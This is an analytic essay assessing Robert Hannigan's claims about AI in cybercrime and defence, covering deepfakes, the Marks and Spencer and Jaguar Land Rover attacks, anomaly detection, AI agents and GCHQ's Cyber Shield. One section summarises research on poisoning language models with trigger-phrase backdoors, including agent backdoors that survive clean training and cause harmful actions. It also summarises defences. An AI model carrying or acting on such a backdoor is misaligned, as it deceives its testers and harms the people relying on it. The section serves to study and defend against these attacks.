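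It is less clear how common such attempts are. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey in which three quarters of security leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. In August 2026 the Swiss centre was still calling live deepfake scams isolated cases. Both could be right, since the survey covered suspected incidents and the centre counts only what people report to it. But some of the suspected incidents may not have involved deepfakes, so the Swiss description is probably the safer guide to live video and voice.

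### Marks and Spencer

Criminals can impersonate people without AI. On 17 April 2025 intruders got into the systems of the retailer Marks and Spencer through what its chairman, Archie Norman, called "sophisticated impersonation". In *Oral evidence* (2025) to the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee, Norman said that the attackers had posed as a particular person, using that person's details, and that a third party was also involved. He did not mention AI when describing how they got in, and nobody has established that it played a part.

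The company noticed the intruders two days later and shut down many of its systems to contain them. Norman estimated the cost at £300 million in lost profit, before insurance. The company lost about £10 million a week while its online shop was closed. The £300 million was then worth roughly $400 million, so this one impersonation cost nearly half as much as all the AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI for the year, though the comparison is loose because one figure is lost profit and the other is mostly stolen money.

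The case also shows that Hannigan's label of "AI-enabled fraud" is too narrow, because the deception led to a ransomware attack on a company's network. AI could make the same approach easier to repeat, which would help attackers most against a company like this one. Norman said that 50,000 people work on its systems and that an attacker needs to be lucky with only one of them.

### Can anyone measure a loss of trust?

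Hannigan's larger claim, that AI undermines the credibility of everything, is much harder to check than a claim about fraud, which has a victim and usually involves a sum of money. There is no agreed way to measure trust in what people see and hear, and that trust can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI. Hannigan gave no measure and no date, so almost any amount of public unease could seem to confirm the claim.

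Some indirect evidence suggests that worry about voice-cloning fraud is outpacing the crime itself. People often ask the Swiss centre whether silent phone calls are a trick to record their voice for cloning. The centre knows of no case in which a scammer has used a brief "hello" this way, and thinks most such calls are automated checks on whether a number is active. This fits Hannigan's concern quite well, because people are growing suspicious of something that is probably harmless.

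But some suspicion is useful, and security teams have long wanted people to trust unexpected emails less. At the university in the phishing trial, 4.1% of staff clicked on a generic password email, down from between 5% and 7% in two similar exercises in 2024. Czybik and colleagues think training may have made people more careful, though holidays and unused accounts could also explain the fall. Showing the damage Hannigan had in mind would require evidence that people now reject genuine messages, calls or videos more often than they used to. Fraud statistics can't provide this evidence, because they don't count the real warnings that people ignored.

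Hannigan also said that there was increasingly "no way of knowing what is false". That is too strong if it means that people can't check. Voices and videos are getting harder to judge by their quality, but a listener can still hang up and call back on a number they already know, as the Swiss centre recommends. The DMARC standard in Hannigan's Active Cyber Defence programme similarly checks where an email came from, not how convincing it looks. It wouldn't have stopped the emails in the university trial, because they came from outside domains and didn't spoof the university's. Calling back also takes time, so even without any fraudulent calls, the loss of trust slows down a company that does it before every large payment.

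## AI as a defensive tool, the security of AI and recovery from attack

In his March 2021 talk for LORCA, Hannigan was almost as sceptical about AI in defence as he was about AI in attack. Infosecurity Magazine reported him as saying that many of the techniques companies described as AI were really automation. He made an exception for anomaly detection, in which software learns what is normal on a network and flags anything that differs. He thought the technique had huge potential but was "not a silver bullet yet".

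### Why false alarms are hard to avoid

An anomaly detector models ordinary behaviour, such as when each employee logs in, which machines exchange data and how much people usually download. It then scores each new event by how unusual it is, and the security team sets the score that triggers an alert. If an accounts clerk logs in from abroad at three in the morning and copies the whole customer database, the score will be high. The detector doesn't need a list of earlier attacks, so it can sometimes catch an intruder who came in through an unreported flaw. But many unusual events are innocent. For example, the clerk may be working on an urgent audit while travelling.

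Hannigan said problems usually come from the data or the model. With too little data or a poor model, a security company will either "flood your customer with false positives" or miss serious threats. Even a very good detector produces many false positives, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a network records 10 million events a day and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others raises 99 genuine alerts and about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes per alert, checking every alert takes about 840 hours, or a full day's work for 105 people.

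Catching 100% of the malicious events would add only one genuine alert. Cutting the false alarm rate helps much more:

| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |

The table assumes the detector still catches 99% of malicious events, but a team that requires a higher score before raising an alert will also miss more attacks.

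This example is a bit too pessimistic because it treats each event separately. An intruder who moves around a network leaves many traces, and the team may need to notice only one. If all 100 malicious events belonged to one attack, a strict detector with a 10% chance of catching each would almost certainly catch at least one, provided the chances were independent. In practice they often aren't, since an intruder who logs in with an employee's real password and copies that person's habits can look normal at every step. This is one reason impersonation of the kind Marks and Spencer suffered is so useful to attackers.

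### What AI agents have changed

AI agents, models that can carry out a series of steps on their own, could reduce the work of checking alerts. An agent can look up the account behind an alert, see what else it did that day and decide whether a person needs to look. If an agent dismissed 99% of the false alerts in the example and passed on 95% of the genuine ones, the analysts would get about 194 alerts a day, nearly half of them genuine, but would miss five genuine ones. Those rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own before trusting an agent with this work.

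Letting an agent act on what it finds is riskier. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. As the journalist Alexander Martin reports his reasoning, an attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or it doesn't, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders often have no such signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent. So a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats, and says organisations can't yet rely on agents to defend them.

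His argument is persuasive for changes to live systems, but weaker for finding flaws, where a defender's agent gets the same clear signal as an attacker's. The British government has already tried this on its own networks through Project DROMOS. Alexander Martin reports that the project, planned as a four-week pilot, grew into work on live government systems and found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. People still have to confirm and fix them. Five years after Hannigan's talk, the NCSC's own position is still close to "not a silver bullet yet".

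### GCHQ's Cyber Shield

On 27 May 2026 GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the agency had drawn up a blueprint for building AI agents into national "machine speed cyber defence". ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) gives the full speech. The NCSC calls the project Cyber Shield. "Red" agents will look for weaknesses as an attacker would, "blue" agents will detect and contain intrusions, and agents in different organisations will share what they learn. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (2026) adds that the plan includes national scanning for exposed vulnerabilities and automatic blocking of known malicious sites. Those parts resemble an extension of Active Cyber Defence, which began under Hannigan. He has made no known public comment on Cyber Shield.

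The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC will supply the platform and information about threats, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents. In May, officials expected the system to be working within five years. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the head of ThreatAware, a security company, who found that timeline startling. He sells a competing remedy, but his concern is reasonable, since the NCSC itself says that some attack work that once took weeks now takes minutes.

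Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* quotes specialists who doubt that organisations with old equipment and slow patching can defend themselves at machine speed. One asked whether anybody would fix what AI agents found. Another, who runs a team that tests companies' defences, said many organisations are breached through weak passwords and configuration mistakes rather than flaws an AI agent would flag. That probably underrates the agents, since one that can exploit such mistakes can presumably also report them. When models from four American companies got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, they mostly used basic methods such as exposed passwords.

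### Poisoned data and altered inputs

An agent that could block traffic across a country would be an attractive target. Hannigan had already discussed the security of AI itself in the 2021 talk. "The data is a huge vulnerability," he said, according to ITPro, and he mentioned research on data poisoning and on tricking a machine into misreading chest X-rays.

Hannigan conflated two attacks that happen at different times. Data poisoning corrupts the data an AI system learns from, so that the finished system behaves wrongly. An attacker can also alter the input to a finished model, for example by making small changes to an X-ray so that a sound model misdiagnoses it. His X-ray example seems to be of this kind. The distinction matters because a hospital could check every training image and still have a model that an altered image fools.

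Poisoning can make a model less accurate, for instance through wrong labels. It can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests tend to miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger. According to the research survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defenders can remove suspicious examples before training, limit their influence during training, or use a small set of clean data to examine and repair the finished model. An anomaly detector has a similar weakness, because it may learn to treat an intruder as normal if the intruder is already on the network while it is learning.

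In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned data an attacker needs. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

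Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents of the same length for that model. If the new finding also holds for much bigger models, collecting more clean text won't weaken the attack.

Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers chose it because it was easy to measure. They assumed that the attacker could get the documents into the training data. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from a later experiment, in which a backdoor could survive later clean training and make an AI agent take harmful actions. This happened more often in larger models, though the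 largest tested had only 4 billion parameters.

Hannigan's warning about poisoning has held up better than his doubts about attackers' use of AI. He was reporting published research rather than forecasting, but he was right to tell a security audience in 2021 that the subject needed much more work.

### Secure by Design

He returned to the subject in October 2025 at the Global Cybersecurity Forum in Riyadh, where he told The Cipher Brief that he was "really concerned that we don't repeat the mistakes of the past with AI". He said companies and governments had spent 20 or 30 years building a digital economy on products that weren't designed with security in mind, and everyone was now suffering the consequences. He named data poisoning as one of the big risks in AI, but didn't say what a company should do about it before adopting an AI system.

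For software in general he pointed to Secure by Design, the policy that makers should build security into products from the start. For example, a device might come with a unique password and install its own updates, so that the customer doesn't have to remember to set a password or update it. This fits the airbag comparison he used to defend Active Cyber Defence in 2018, but it fits less well with his blaming customers that year for WannaCry.

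Hannigan said regulators in most countries were making Secure by Design compulsory, but that it was "going to take years to follow through". His timescale looks right. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote in 2025 that the industry knew how to build secure products but lacked the commercial incentives. Buyers usually can't tell a secure product from an insecure one, so a maker who spends more on security may only end up with a more expensive product. In November 2026 the British government was still planning to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches caused by insecure products.

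Even a strict rule for new products would do little about old ones. The NCSC's Richard Horne complained in November 2026 that Britain had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades, partly by running systems after their makers had stopped supporting them. Hannigan's advice could still make a difference for AI systems because they are newer, but their makers face the same commercial pressure to release products quickly.

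### Jaguar Land Rover's five weeks

At the same forum, Hannigan told City AM that there was "absolutely no need" for a major company to be offline for weeks or months after an attack (*Ex-GCHQ chief*). He said thousands of companies protect themselves every day and recover quickly even when an attacker gets through. City AM put the limit at a few days, but the word it quoted from Hannigan was "quickly".

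He was talking about the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Its British factories stopped production on 1 September 2025 and stayed shut for five weeks, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. Jaguar Land Rover's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) announced on 23 September that the pause would be extended by another week. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations. The company itself made a loss of nearly £500 million and had £196 million in extraordinary costs, according to the Institute of Directors' article *Board Cyber Warning*. Neither that article nor Computer Weekly's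 says that the attackers used AI.

The JLR case shows that a large company can be offline for weeks, but Hannigan's claim that it needn't have been is hard to test. As he pointed out, companies that recover in two days rarely make the news, and he gave no figures for them. A fair test would rate companies' preparations before any attack and then compare recovery times, because judging preparation by speed of recovery would make the argument circular. His claim is plausible for a company that keeps clean copies of its data off the network, divides the network so that an intruder can't reach everything, and practises rebuilding it. But a car factory also has to restart its production lines and suppliers. The Cyber Monitoring Centre looked at how long JLR took to restart after the first Covid lockdown and estimated that full recovery might not come until January 2026.

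This statement also reassures companies that they can avoid disaster if they buy the right defences, which helps BlueVoyant.

Hannigan told City AM that the government "can't protect every company" and should concentrate on its own systems and critical industries such as utilities. The first users of Cyber Shield match that list almost exactly. He thought other companies' boards were responsible for protecting them, although he supported the government's guarantee of a £1.5 billion loan to help JLR's suppliers.

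The loan shows the difficulty with leaving security to boards. A large part of the £1.9 billion fell on other businesses, and a board that counts only its own likely losses will spend less on security than would be best for the country. Hannigan told The Cipher Brief that companies must now worry about the security of tens of thousands of suppliers, but in this case an attack on the company harmed its suppliers. Better security of their own wouldn't have helped them much, because their customer had stopped buying parts.

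### What Ukraine shows about joint defence

Ukraine is Hannigan's best example of successful defence. He told The Cipher Brief that it had withstood an "avalanche of attacks" from Russia because of a "coalition of defense" made up of technology companies, allied governments and its own talented citizens. He also called its defence a victory for cloud computing. Ukraine moved data and services to computers outside the country, where Russian forces couldn't destroy them.

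Cooperation probably did matter a great deal, but Hannigan himself had said in 2023 that Russia's own choices were part of the explanation. Large technology companies also had political and moral reasons to defend a country under invasion, and they are unlikely to do the same for a carmaker. Hannigan worried that some companies could be torn between East and West in a future conflict. Storing data in the cloud protects it from missiles but not from someone who has stolen an administrator's password.

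Organisations can share information more easily than they can share engineers. If one organisation detects a new attack and others can block it within minutes, the attacker has to find a new method more often. Cyber Shield depends on this, and on companies trusting the government and each other enough to take part.

### Ciaran Martin and the balance between attack and defence

Ciaran Martin, who set up the NCSC with Hannigan, takes a wider view of the same problem. In Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* he asks why the catastrophes that many people predicted have not happened, and gives three reasons:

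- People don't leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, the cancellations were chaotic but every plane in the air landed safely.
- Only a few states and groups have been able to carry out the most destructive attacks, and most of them weigh the consequences first.
- Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Both sides scan for known vulnerabilities, for example, and the result depends on who does it better and whether anyone acts on the warnings.

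Ciaran Martin worries most about AI giving powerful tools to more people, including terrorists who wouldn't show the restraint of a state. Hannigan had described a market in such tools years earlier, but he saw it mainly as a source of crime. They largely agree on defence. Martin sees no automatic reason for defenders to lose the race against attackers, and after the JLR attack he advised every organisation to work out which networks matter to it, protect them better and plan for losing them.

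If Chismon is right, having the same tools may not be enough, since defenders have to be much more careful with them. The NCSC is more optimistic in its 2026 annual report. It expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, because they control the network, can monitor and change it, and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, but it warns that this is "not a given". To benefit, an organisation has to know what is on its network and be able to change it quickly. A large bank can probably do both, but a small parts supplier with one IT contractor probably can't.

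### Small firms and old systems

The main objection to Hannigan's advice is that some organisations may be unable to follow it. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC told organisations on 1 December 2026 to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours. A small firm may have nobody to install a patch on a Saturday night, and some machines are so old that their makers no longer issue patches. An accountant quoted by Computer Weekly said that better security may cost too much for small suppliers, and that even an attack in proportion to their size could put them out of business.

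The objection is strongest for patching and detection, where defenders have to keep up with the attacker. It is weaker for recovery, because a clean backup that the intruder can't reach is just as useful after a fast attack as after a slow one. Taking an unnecessary machine off the internet also takes very little effort. Ordinary good practice still works against most AI-assisted attacks, but firms that neglect it now have less margin for error, as Alexander Martin reports.

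In April 2026 the government announced £90 million to help small and medium-sized firms with security, less than a twentieth of the estimated cost of the JLR attack. The managed security services that Hannigan recommended in 2018 could also help small firms by letting them share specialists who work through the night, but the firms would need to find a security company that still has room for new clients.
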